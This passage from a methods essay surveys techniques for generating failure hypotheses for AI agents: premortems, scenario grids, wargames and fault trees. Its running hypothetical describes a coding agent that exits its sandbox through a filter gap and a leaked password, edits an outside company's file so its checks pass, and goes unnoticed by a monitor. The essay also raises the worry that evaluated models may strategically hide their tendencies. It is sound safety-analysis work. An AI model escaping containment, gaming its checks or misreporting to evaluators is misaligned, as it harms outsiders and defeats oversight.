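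A group can use a fishbone diagram as a prompt in any of these procedures. They write the failure at the head of the fish and label the bones with categories of cause. In factories, the categories are often people, methods, machines, materials, measurement and environment. For each bone, the group asks what could have contributed to the failure, then repeatedly asks why. Under "measurement", someone might write that the monitor missed the outside connection. Asked why, they might say that it logged the agent's own commands but not the connections that an installation program opened. Asked why again, they might say that whoever configured the monitor assumed that installation programs only contact the package server.

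Unlike a blank sheet, a fishbone diagram with an empty bone shows which category of causes the group hasn't considered. But the factory categories fit AI awkwardly. The model's learned habits could go under machines, methods or materials, and a group may leave them out of all three. Bones labelled training, instructions, tools, access, monitoring and staff would suit the agent better.

### How short people's lists are

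People who write down their ideas alone don't have to wait their turn, but they still have to think of the causes. Gettys, Manning and colleagues (1980), in *Hypothesis Generation*, summarised three years of experiments for the US Office of Naval Research on how well people do this. In one experiment, professional mechanics and students who knew something about cars read descriptions of faulty cars and listed possible causes. Both groups averaged about 3.4 causes per problem. Together, the participants listed 17.8 different causes per problem, and a statistical estimate put the number of possible causes at 21.5, so the average person listed about 16% of the possible causes.

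That figure may understate how well the participants did, because some of the missing causes were probably so unlikely that a sensible mechanic would ignore them. Gettys and colleagues could not tell which. The participants' confidence is harder to excuse. They also estimated how likely their lists were to contain the real cause, and if all those estimates had been right, the probabilities of the pooled causes would have added up to about 5, although such a total cannot exceed 1.

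Another task avoided the problem of unlikely causes. Participants saw some of the courses a university student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in, leaving out any with a probability below 2%. Gettys and colleagues had 166,858 enrolment records, so they could calculate the chance that a list included the student's actual major.

| Who made the list | Chance that it contained the right answer |
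|---|---|
| One person | 33.5% |
| Four people talking | 42.7% |
| Four people working separately, lists pooled | 54.0% |

By this measure, four people in conversation were worth only 1.8 people working apart, which fits well with the brainstorming experiments.

If each of four people misses the answer 66.5% of the time, and their misses are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.665⁴, or about 20%. Pooling would then succeed 80% of the time, but it actually succeeded 54% of the time because people think of the same subjects and forget the same ones. Larger pools did better, but the gains usually stopped somewhere between 15 and 20 people. A failure panel with five sandbox engineers would probably gain less from adding a sixth than from adding someone who writes the documentation.

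Expertise helped only slightly. On a similar task, professional advisers who helped students plan their courses made lists with a 50.6% chance of containing the right answer, compared with 47.7% for students and 88.9% for a perfect list. Gettys and colleagues had expected a bigger difference between advisers and students. But they chose tasks that students could also do, so these results don't show that an outsider could replace the security engineer.

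One explanation for the poor lists is how people search their memory. They seem to search with only two or three of the available facts, discard hypotheses that do not fit the rest, and stop early. In one study, participants tended to add a new hypothesis only if it was nearly as plausible as the best one they already had. This is reasonable for a mechanic with a deadline, but not for failure analysis, where an unlikely cause may do the most damage. People who mistake an incomplete list for a complete one also assign too much probability to its entries.

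The first answer people hear can also steer which others they think of. Participants were told that an unknown place had unusual smells, that most people spent little time there, and that it opened only during business hours. Those who first heard "bakery" as a possible answer tended to think of restaurants and flower shops, while those who first heard "dump" were more likely to suggest chemical plants and public toilets. Similarly, if the facilitator of a meeting about the agent opens with "it was probably the filter", the group may well spend the rest of the meeting discussing filters.

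Gettys and colleagues found a simple correction for this bias. They asked people to come up with a hypothesis that fitted the facts "for another reason". The bias almost disappeared among those who managed it. A facilitator can do the same by asking how the agent could have reached the outside computer if every filter rule had been correct.

### The premortem

A premortem changes the question from what might go wrong to what has gone wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein made the method widely known. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the procedure:

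1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they go round until the leader has recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

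The premortem is largely the nominal group technique with a different opening. Its new element is permission to be negative. Because the leader starts by declaring that the project has failed, explaining why is a contribution and no longer a sign of disloyalty. Klein describes a military software project in which a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version that they had been reluctant to mention.

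Klein supports the method with a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. He writes that imagining an event as having already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". According to *The premortem*, an online review of the research, the study showed only that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

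The word "correctly" therefore has no support in that study. If one group gives ten reasons and another gives thirteen, the extra three could all be wrong. They probably are not, because the number of good ideas rose closely with the total number in the experiment with the schoolboys, but that experiment used a different task. Anyone who quotes the 30% as a gain in accuracy is relying on Klein's wording rather than the study's result.

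Later experiments mostly measured people's confidence in a plan. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 influenza and divided them among five conditions. *The premortem* reports that imagining the plan had failed lowered confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott had 53 students judge a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a security breach. A premortem lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task.

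Lower confidence in a plan is useful only if people were too confident in it before. People probably are too confident in most plans, but these experiments can't show whether the students had found the plan's real faults.

*Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017) tested premortems with 52 US Army cadets, who planned and carried out six timed exercises in teams, using either a premortem or the usual military review of a plan. When teams used a premortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer. These gains in performance came on tasks where teams learned within minutes whether their plans had worked.

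Gallop, Willy and Bischoff published the most relevant test for failure analysis in 2016, and *The premortem* also describes it. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The scenario came from a real project that ran into a serious problem its planners had missed. Judges who did not know which method each team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. Premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and they were more likely to name the kind of problem that the real planners had missed.

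That result is encouraging, but brainstorming is a weak baseline. If the premortem teams followed Klein's steps, their members also wrote down their reasons separately, and three decades of experiments suggest that this alone would have given them an advantage. A fairer comparison would have both groups write separately and change only the opening announcement. Peabody came closer to this by comparing premortems with a method in which people consider the worst case. Among 72 people who worked alone, the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons they produced. In another experiment with 82 people, some alone and some in groups, the premortem produced more. The two methods led to different kinds of reasons in both experiments, which supports using more than one method.

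Practitioners are more enthusiastic. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run facilities for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged the technique very favourably. Before the review started, the site had credited the technique with greatly improving its risk identification, so the review is closer to a recommendation than a test.

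On this evidence, a premortem is worth an hour of a team's time. It probably makes people give more reasons, and it makes them less sure of the plan. The claim that it leads them to the right reasons depends largely on the torpedo experiment.

### A premortem on the agent example

Suppose that the company runs a premortem a week before it tests the coding agent. The leader gathers five people, describes the sandbox, the filter and the monitor, and announces that the test went so badly that the company has cancelled the project. After five minutes of silent writing, their lists might include the following:

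| Who wrote it | Reason for the failure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox engineer | I copied the network filter from an older project, and one of its rules let the agent out | Read the rules |
| Security engineer | Someone left a working password in the project files | Search the files |
| Engineer on night duty | The monitor had raised so many false alarms that I had stopped looking | Count last month's alerts |
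| Product manager | We were behind schedule and skipped the review of the setup | Look at the calendar |
| Model trainer | The model was misaligned | Nothing yet |

The first four entries are specific, and the team could check them all in a morning. Two of them are things people rarely volunteer about their own work. All four are also causes of ordinary project failures: old settings, careless passwords, tired staff and deadlines. The participants have seen these before, so they think of them quickly.

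The trainer's entry names no mechanism, so it is a label and not yet a failure hypothesis. The leader should ask what the model would do and what in its training would make it do that. The answer might be that training rewarded passing the checks by any route. Someone could test that in a sandbox with no network access by leaving the checks open to editing.

The table omits several things. Nobody mentions the documentation, because the person who wrote it was not invited. Text planted in a package is also missing. Each entry gives a single cause, although the login needed both a working password and a gap in the filter. A participant could have written down the combination, but people asked for reasons tend to give them one at a time. Questions of timing, such as how many seconds pass between the agent's first outside connection and the alert, are unlikely to come up unless someone has the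 monitor's design in front of them.

The announcement itself causes a less obvious omission. The leader said that the project had failed, so the participants looked for things that would end a project and missed failures that hurt only outsiders or that nobody notices. If the agent had changed the other company's file, passed its checks and set off no alarm, the company running the test would have counted it as a success. The leader could run the exercise again, this time announcing that the test went well but that three months later a stranger telephoned to say the agent had been inside their computer. That version would probably produce more ideas about the monitor and the logs, and it would take only another ten minutes.

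### Language models as participants

In the 1970s, Gettys and colleagues built a computer aid that was an early precursor to using language models for this work. They asked people which subjects each course suggested, then merged and stored the answers. Given several courses, the computer displayed the subjects that people had suggested for enough of them, and participants could add any of these to their own lists. With the aid, the chance that a student's list contained the right answer rose from 47.7% to 57.0%, and for professional advisers from 50.6% to 60.3%. People recognised plausible hypotheses that they had failed to recall. They added almost nothing that the computer's list lacked, so that list alone would have done about as well as a person with the aid.

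A language model can fill the same role without anyone collecting answers first. Its output isn't limited by fear of offending a superior or by waiting for a turn to speak, and it can produce a hundred lists before a panel could meet. Language models can also work through structured methods such as STPA, but here they only contribute ideas alongside the human members of the group.

A hundred lists are more useful than one only if they differ. People's lists overlapped a good deal, and repeated answers from one model could well overlap more, since they all come from the same training. Using models from several companies may help less than it appears to, because developers train them on much of the same text. An analyst can measure the overlap by counting how many new mechanisms each list adds, ignoring differences in wording. When several lists in a row add none, running that model again is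 a waste of time, and a different prompt or a different person would help more.

The model's instructions probably matter too. If analysts give it the whole description of the agent and ask for causes, they may get the filter and the password as answers every time. They could instead copy the computer aid and ask separately what could follow from the password, the package server and the way the checks work.

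Some researchers use models as simulated experts, which estimate probabilities as a human panel would. Jackson and colleagues report that teams modelling AI-enabled cyberattacks have tried this alongside human experts, mainly because qualified people are scarce and expensive. Results so far are mixed. Some simulated experts have produced risk estimates that correlate highly with those of people or with known answers, and telling a model to answer as a particular kind of expert helped. But Selby and colleagues, whose work Jackson and colleagues review, found that models favoured well-documented contexts and were inconsistent with one another. Other researchers obtained coherent estimates of cybersecurity risks that pointed in a plausible direction, but nobody has shown that they are accurate. Human experts also disagree about these questions, so their estimates are an uncertain standard of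 comparison.

Jackson and colleagues recommend putting simulated experts through a structured process such as Delphi, as one would with human experts. This would make their reasoning easier to inspect. But twelve copies of one model would still not provide independent opinions, so their agreement after three rounds would be very weak evidence that they are right.

Asking AI systems how AI systems fail is also circular. Jackson and colleagues point out that the model making the estimates has the same kind of architecture as the system being assessed. They worry that more capable models, which may recognise when they are part of an evaluation, could give systematically or even strategically biased answers. In the agent example, the company might ask the agent's underlying model to list the ways the agent could go wrong. If training has left the model with a tendency to gain access to more machines,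 it may be unable to report that tendency or may have a reason to omit it.

The problem is much worse for some uses of models than for others. If a model adds a bad hypothesis to a list, it takes someone only a few minutes to check. If a model gets a probability wrong, the error goes into the total and nobody may ever notice. A model that declares a list complete, or deletes entries as implausible, can leave out or remove a hypothesis about its own behaviour. It therefore makes sense to let models add to a list and to leave the pruning to people, with a model from another developer as a partial check.

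People should also write their own lists before they see the model's. The bakery experiment suggests that a fluent list of forty causes would influence where everyone who read it looked for others, and the night engineer might never mention the muted alarms.

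## Scenario planning and wargames

Scenario planning begins with circumstances that could occur together, whereas a premortem tends to produce causes one at a time. Analysts combine these circumstances into several contrasting futures and ask what would go wrong in each. In a wargame, people play the parties involved and must respond to each other's moves.

### From a question to four stories

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces scenario analysis to the 1960s, when Herman Kahn and other strategists worked on it at RAND. It became famous in business after Shell used it and coped with the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. One success is weak evidence for a method, since companies whose scenarios didn't help them had little reason to publicise the failure.

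The usual steps, applied to the agent example, are these:

1. Choose a focal question with a time limit. The company might ask how one of its test agents could interfere with an outside computer in the next year without anyone stopping it.
2. List the driving forces that could change the answer, such as the capability of the models, the number of tests, release dates, supervision and network access.
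3. Separate the predictable forces from the uncertain ones. The company will almost certainly test more capable models next year, so they belong in every story. It doesn't know how closely anyone will watch the tests.
4. Build contrasting futures from the uncertainties that matter most.
5. Ask what would go wrong in each future and whether current plans would cope.

In the simplest version of step 4, analysts pick two uncertainties and draw them as crossed axes. They then write a story for each of the four combinations of extremes.

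| | Agents may reach only the package server | Agents may reach the whole internet |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer watches every run | An agent gets out through a gap in the filter, and the engineer halts it within a minute | The agent visits so many sites that the engineer can't tell which visits belong to the task |
| Someone reads the logs a week later | Every agent that week can use the same gap | The other company finds the changed file first |

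The top right corner is the most useful here because it describes a failure under supervision. In that story an engineer is watching and still misses the login, whereas people tend to think of supervision as either present or absent.

The grid gives at most four stories, so analysts have to leave out every other uncertainty or settle it in advance. The stories also depend heavily on which two uncertainties become the axes. Six uncertainties allow fifteen grids, and a company that had chosen release dates and the number of agents would have written four different stories.

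### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis allows more than two uncertainties. Analysts list the dimensions of a problem and give each a few possible values. Every way of choosing one value per dimension is then a candidate scenario. For the agent example, they could use five dimensions with three values each:

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Connection that the company allows | None; package server only; whole internet |
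| Where the agent gets packages | Copies already in the sandbox; package server; any website |
| Supervision | An engineer watches live; an engineer on call receives alerts; someone reads the logs later |
| Time of the run | Working day; evening; overnight |
| Agents running at once | One; ten; one thousand |

This gives 3⁵ = 243 scenarios, many of which make no sense. Analysts remove these by comparing values two at a time and striking out pairs that cannot occur together, a step known as cross-consistency assessment. Five dimensions form ten pairs, each with nine pairs of values, so there are 90 pairs of values to check. Striking out one removes every scenario that contains it, which is 27 of the original 243, because the other three dimensions can still take any of their 27 combinations.

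Suppose the analysts make these exclusions:

- An agent with no connection can't get packages from the package server or from a website, and an agent that may reach only the package server can't get them from any website. These three exclusions remove 81 scenarios and leave 162.
- One engineer can't watch a thousand agents live. This pair appears in 27 scenarios, but 9 of them have already gone, so it removes 18 and leaves 144.
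- The company has nobody to watch live overnight. This removes another 12 and leaves 132.

One of these exclusions is a mistake. An agent allowed to reach only the package server can still get packages from any website if the filter has a gap, as it does in the agent example. The analysts assumed the safeguard works, so they struck out scenarios in which it fails. Restoring that pair brings back 22 scenarios, for a total of 154. It is safer to strike out only contradictory pairs and mark other implausible ones as unlikely.

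Checking pairs saves a lot of work in large tables. Ten dimensions with three values each give 59,049 scenarios but only 405 pairs of values. However, checking pairs misses contradictions that appear only when three values are combined, as when a budget might cover any two of a company's plans but not all three.

Analysts still have to choose which of the remaining scenarios to write up. The table has an advantage over the grid here because it lets them choose scenarios that differ in four or five dimensions. This makes the circumstances diverse, but two very different scenarios could still end in the same failure by the same mechanism.

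### Scenario sets for AI

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined this method with workshops. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, published in April 2025, contains five futures it developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The team chose five uncertainties: AI capability, ownership and access, safety, the level of use, and geopolitics. Two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. Testing every outcome against every other reduced these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

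A vote is a reasonable way to choose scenarios for busy civil servants, but a failure analyst would do better to keep all 13. The eight rejected scenarios may have included some that only one or two experts knew enough to take seriously.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is an update from June. The team kept the uncertainties broadly the same but, after comments from reviewers, made AI's effect on jobs a separate uncertainty from how widely people use AI. Combining the two makes it hard to describe a future with wide use and few job losses, such as the Augmented Growth scenario in the new set.

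| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | Security | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Safeguards contain most harms | Losses in certain sectors |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Safeguards struggle to contain many harms | Considerable losses |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | Systems are mostly secure | Many new roles |
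| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Relatively strong | Widespread losses |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Misaligned systems pose severe risks | Widespread losses |

GO-Science wrote these scenarios so that departments could test policies against them, so it left out any response by the UK government. It also gave no probabilities, which is wise because the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenario exercises can lead experts to assign too much probability to the futures they have imagined. The scenarios provide little material for failure hypotheses. Take-Off describes a clear incentive for developers to neglect safety, because they are racing one another, but a reader still has to work out what a misaligned system would do and how it would get past its safeguards.

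Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) used a much larger table in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, with 14 dimensions ranging from the speed of AI progress to corporate governance. Four dimensions had four values and ten had three, giving 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544, combinations. They asked experts and other informed people to rate the impact and likelihood of every value, and received 42 completed surveys on impact and 79 on likelihood. A fast takeoff, meaning an abrupt jump to very powerful AI, had the highest average impact (0.88 out of 1) but a likelihood of only 0.45.

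Nobody could read fifteen million scenarios, so Kilian and colleagues worked with pairs of values. They averaged the ratings within each pair, and a clustering algorithm sorted 1,120 pairs into four groups with similar averages. From these groups they wrote four futures:

- In Balancing Act, AI advances slowly, countries turn inward, and cyberattacks are the main danger.
- In Accelerating Change, technology companies gain power at the expense of states, and society can't adapt fast enough.
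- In Shadow Intelligent Networks, many modest AI systems become more capable by communicating with one another, and people struggle to control the network.
- In Emergence, a sudden jump in capability during an arms race produces an AI that seeks power.

The third future adds to the single-path models, most of which focus on one or a few very capable systems. But the method behind the futures has serious problems. It reduces millions of combinations to four stories, the same number a grid produces. It also groups conditions because people rated them similarly, which is not evidence that they would occur together.

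The averages are misleading as well. Artificial general intelligence had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff had 0.55, so the pair received the average, 0.53, even though two conditions together can't be more likely than either one alone. The original ratings don't behave like probabilities either. Respondents gave 0.42 to advanced AI arriving within 20 years, 0.66 to it arriving in 20 to 40 years, and 0.43 to it arriving later. These add up to 1.51, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't total more than 1. The four futures are best read as prompts, and the survey's dates as a record of opinion in 2022.

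Analysts can also use history to cut down a large table. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) combined types of attacker, target and cyberattack and got 560 combinations. They removed unrealistic ones, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded defence targets, and preferred those that had been common in the past. This suits their aim of estimating probabilities, because common attacks come with data. It is riskier for finding new failures, since AI may enable amateurs to attack well-guarded targets. Murray and colleagues partly guard against this by also looking for attacks that language models make possible for the first time.

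Dimensions can also show which kinds of failure an existing list leaves out. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six well-known risks using seven dimensions:

- Intent: whether anyone means to cause harm.
- Competency: whether the model succeeds at something harmful or fails at something it should do.
- Entity: whether the risk comes from humans, AI or both.
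- Polarity: whether it involves one agent or several interacting.
- Linearity: whether the causes form a simple chain or feed back on one another.
- Reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or spreads to outsiders.
- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of other effects.

Six of these dimensions have two values and entity has three, which gives 2⁶ × 3, or 192, possible types of risk. Chin classifies six risks this way (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict) and marks a dimension as "variable" where a risk could take more than one value. Even counting every type that "variable" allows, the six risks cover at most 40 of the 192.

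He doesn't claim that his list is complete, and the types it leaves empty make good prompts. For example, none of the six risks combines harmful intent with an incompetent model. A criminal might tell an agent to lock one company's files, and the agent might lock a hospital's by mistake. Someone thinking only about capable models could easily miss this plausible failure.

Having an example of each of the 192 types would still not guarantee good coverage. The agent example is unintentional and linear, and it directly harms an outsider, so it belongs to the same type as carbon emissions from data centres. The two have almost nothing else in common, and a safeguard against one would not protect against the other.

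Chin draws one pathway for how each of the six risks could happen, though he acknowledges that each could happen in other ways. In his pathway for gradual loss of control, companies adopt capable AI widely, workers lose their jobs and cannot afford basic necessities, and humans lose their autonomy. Six pathways are better than one, but the table would allow far more.

### What a wargame adds

In a scenario, the writer decides how everyone behaves, whereas in a wargame the players decide and a facilitator or a set of rules determines what follows. A tabletop exercise is a fairly small wargame, usually playable in a few hours around a table or online. Kokotajlo and colleagues used wargames when preparing *AI 2027*, in which each government and company has to react to the others' last move.

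Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams race to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as the industrial or agricultural revolution did. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players.

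Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, choose up to two policy actions (such as a treaty or a blockade), and divide up their AI research effort. They commit to these choices before seeing what the other teams have done, and can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

The most important failure in these games is a cyber or military attack by the bloc that is behind. It sees the other bloc, usually a government and its companies, come close to transformative AI and attacks because it fears losing its independence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues often saw strong safety efforts end in failure because a government that was behind started a conflict. This can happen even if the leading bloc's AI is perfectly safe, so a group listing the faults of AI systems would have no reason to include it.

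Other failures arise from how players expect their rivals to act. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, the facilitator sometimes asked each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. Players in company roles spent a lot of time telling governments that safety was important but often put off the safety work until the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a delay to the team about to deploy, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to accept.

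A brainstorming group could have thought of "a treaty partner cheats". The game adds the circumstances that make cheating attractive, such as weak verification and a rival who is one turn from winning.

### The rules and the facilitator

Some of the storylines that recur across the 43 games come largely from the rules, so their recurrence is weak evidence that they would happen in reality. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that governments nearly always react too slowly, but they had designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They also found that the United States has more trouble than China in nationalising AI companies, but American players who tried it had to pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or legal challenges.

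Players' behaviour is more informative when no rule requires it. For example, the players representing the Chinese government and its technology company spent most of their turns planning at the same table, although the facilitator had presented them as separate teams. The refusals to delay deployment are harder to interpret because the teams had victory conditions, and a delay could make them lose the game.

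The facilitator also has considerable influence. One or more of the same three people facilitated every game in the study. They had also helped design the game, and they wrote the paper with one other researcher. They sometimes differed in how they handled a nationalisation or judged the safety of an advanced system. They also regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions are not independent. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

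The players were also a narrow group. Most came from Europe or North America, and many were working or training in AI development or governance. They were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The finding that China is more consistent than the United States in reducing risk is therefore mainly evidence of how Western players imagine China. Players also often objected when a single company became rich enough to control what happened next, although the facilitators point to the East India Company as a precedent. Players can exclude a failure from a game because it seems implausible to them, just as analysts can strike it out of a table.

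The repeatability of these results is largely untested, because the same three people ran every game. A better test would have several facilitators who didn't help design the game each run it from the same opening position with different groups, then compare the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop their own games and share what they learn, which would also show how much the results depend on the rules. China seized Taiwan's chip factories in about a third of the more recent games. That is a good reason to examine the possibility, but it doesn't mean the probability is one third.

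### The agent example

Suppose the analysts choose one of the 154 scenarios from the table. A thousand agents run overnight, they are allowed to reach only the package server, and one engineer is on call. If each agent sets off one false alarm during an eight-hour night, the engineer receives one about every 29 seconds. No one can check alarms at that rate, so the engineer mutes them and misses an alert about an outside connection.

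The night engineer had already admitted to muting the alarms during the premortem. The scenario adds the hypothesis that the problem will get worse as the company runs more agents, even if the engineer is careful. Before buying more computing power, the company can test this by counting last month's alerts per agent.

A short game would bring out incentives. Four people could play the head of product, the safety lead, the engineer on call and the outside company. The facilitator announces that a rival has just released a similar agent, and the game might continue like this:

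1. The head of product brings the release forward by a month.
2. The safety lead, who now has too little time, agrees to run more agents overnight.
3. The engineer raises the threshold for alerts in order to get some sleep.
4. The outside company reports a strange login.
5. The head of product waits two days before answering, because admitting a fault could delay the release.
6. On the second night, another agent gets out through the same gap.

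Each decision is understandable, and none of the players wanted the outcome. The slow reply is the best finding because it turns one changed file into several. The premortem participants missed it, probably because none of them had to represent the outside company.

Neither exercise shows how the agent got out. The table has a value for "package server only" but nothing about the old rule in the filter. In the game, the facilitator declares that an agent has reached the outside computer. Both exercises also omit text planted in a package and training that rewards passing the checks by any route. The analysts could add a dimension for the source of the text the agent reads, but only if one of them had already thought that such text might be hostile.

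## Fault trees

Analysts can draw a fault tree to work out how the agent could get out of its sandbox. They assume that it has got out, then work backwards, one cause at a time, until they reach causes that somebody can check. Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, trace the method to the early 1960s, when Watson of Bell Telephone Laboratories used it on the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile.

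NASA and the nuclear industry were slower to adopt fault trees. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up such analysis after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) became the leading reference. NASA may have given up too much, because a fault tree helps people find failure hypotheses even if they don't trust its probabilities.

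### From the top event to basic events

Analysts build a fault tree in four steps:

1. Fix the top event, which is the outcome to explain. Here it is "the agent acts on an outside computer that it has no permission to touch".
2. Ask for its immediate causes.
3. Join the causes with a gate. Under an OR gate any one cause is enough, and under an AND gate all of them must occur.
4. Do the same for each cause, and stop at basic events, which the analysts do not break down further.

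The word "immediate" matters because an analyst who traces the login straight back to "the model is misaligned" skips every step at which a safeguard could have stopped the login.

Andrews and Lunt advise analysts to list all the inputs to a gate before developing any one of them, which helps a group that has just heard "it was probably the filter". Analysts should also assume no miracles, so they can't count on the outside computer happening to be switched off that night. They should word each event as a specific failure, such as "the filter lets through a connection to an unlisted address" rather than just "the filter".

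For the agent example, suppose the agent can request access to more addresses, and the filter allows it unless an engineer refuses. The analysts might draw the following tree. The probabilities are invented and cover one month of tests.

- Top event: the agent acts on an outside computer without permission. OR gate:
  - Branch A: the agent leaves the sandbox to make its checks pass. AND gate:
    - Training has put the agent under pressure to score well (0.2).
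    - A network route is open that should be closed (0.1).
  - Branch B: the agent takes the outside computer for part of its task. AND gate:
    - An instruction is ambiguous (0.1).
    - No human checks the agent's request for access (0.3).
  - Branch C: a wrong entry in the sandbox's address list sends the agent to the outside computer when it looks for the package server (0.01).

Branch C is easy to miss in a meeting because the agent does nothing wrong in it.

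Branches A and B also require the password to be in the project files. The company knows it is there, so the analysts can treat its presence as a house event, which is what engineers call an event that is definitely true or definitely false. They can leave it out of the calculation, but deleting the password would rule out both branches.

### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. The agent's tree has three minimal cut sets:

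- pressure to score well and an open network route
- an ambiguous instruction and no human check
- a wrong entry in the address list

Each set is a compact failure hypothesis. It lists the causes, and the path up the tree supplies the mechanism. The first set gives the hypothesis that training rewarded the agent for passing its checks by any means and an old filter rule left a route open, so the agent logged in to the outside computer and changed a file that its checks depended on. Nobody in the premortem wrote down a combination like this.

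The number of events in a cut set is informative even without probabilities. A wrong address is enough to cause the failure on its own because there is no second safeguard, so it is worth examining even though it is unlikely.

In a larger tree, the minimal cut sets are hard to see, so analysts find them with algebra. They write OR as addition and AND as multiplication, then simplify using three rules: XX = X, X + X = X, and X + XY = X. The last rule removes combinations that include unnecessary events. Andrews and Lunt point out that two engineers will probably draw different trees for the same failure, but if the logic is the same, so are the minimal cut sets. Teams comparing their work should therefore compare these sets rather than the shapes of their diagrams.

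### One branch against the whole tree

If the branches are independent, the calculation is short:

P(A) = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

P(B) = 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03

P(C) = 0.01

P(top event) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.059

An analyst who followed only the most likely path, branch B, would report 0.03, about half the total, even if every step in the chain were right.

Adding the branch probabilities gives 0.06, which is slightly too high because the branches can overlap. Engineers often accept such an upper bound. For a tree with 100,000 minimal cut sets, an exact calculation would have to correct for overlaps among about five billion pairs of sets, and then among triples.

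The tree also helps to rank repairs. A human check on every request would reduce the total from 5.9% to 3.0%, while closing the stray network route would reduce it only to 4.0%. Andrews and Lunt describe several "importance measures" that formalise this comparison. One of them, the Fussell-Vesely measure, gives the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing a given event. It is 51% for the missing human check and 34% for the open route. These rankings are only as reliable as the invented probabilities. If the company doubled its estimate for the open route, the total would be 7.8%, and closing the route would become the better repair, since it would reduce the total to 4.0% and the human check would reduce it only to 5.0%.

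### One cause in two places

So far, the events have been independent, but in a real company one lapse can cause several of them. Suppose that in 5% of months the company skips its review of the test setup, and that a skipped review always leaves a network route open and nobody assigned to check the agent's requests. The skipped review is then a cause under both branch A and branch B.

The total is easiest to recompute by treating the two kinds of month separately. After a skipped review, branch A requires only the pressure to score well and branch B requires only the ambiguous instruction, so the probability of the top event is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.287. In other months it is still 0.059. The total is 0.05 × 0.287 + 0.95 × 0.059, or about 7.0%.

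Now suppose that the skipped review affects branch B alone, where it leaves the instruction ambiguous and removes the human check. With I for the instruction, H for the missing human check and S for the skipped review, branch B becomes

(I + S)(H + S) = IH + IS + HS + S = IH + S.

The skipped review is now a minimal cut set on its own, so the top event is certain in any month when the review is skipped. The total probability is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.059, or about 10.6%.

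| What the skipped review causes | New minimal cut sets | Total if analysts treat the conditions as unrelated | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open route (branch A) and no human check (branch B) | Skipped review with pressure to score well; skipped review with an ambiguous instruction | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| An ambiguous instruction and no human check (both branch B) | Skipped review alone | 7.7% | 10.6% |

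In the third column, the analysts have raised each affected probability to allow for skipped reviews but still treat the failures as independent. Under an OR gate, this mistake makes the estimate only slightly too high. Under an AND gate, it hides the most likely way to fail, in which one skipped review disables both safeguards.

In Andrews and Lunt's worked example, a tank has a level control that stops the pump when the tank is full, and a separate safety cut-off in case the control fails. Eight of the nine minimal cut sets for an overflow contain two failures, one in each system. The ninth contains only one failure, a relay with its contacts stuck closed, because both systems stop the pump through that relay. That failure accounts for about 38% of the probability of an overflow.

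### ASI-PATH, a fault tree for superintelligence

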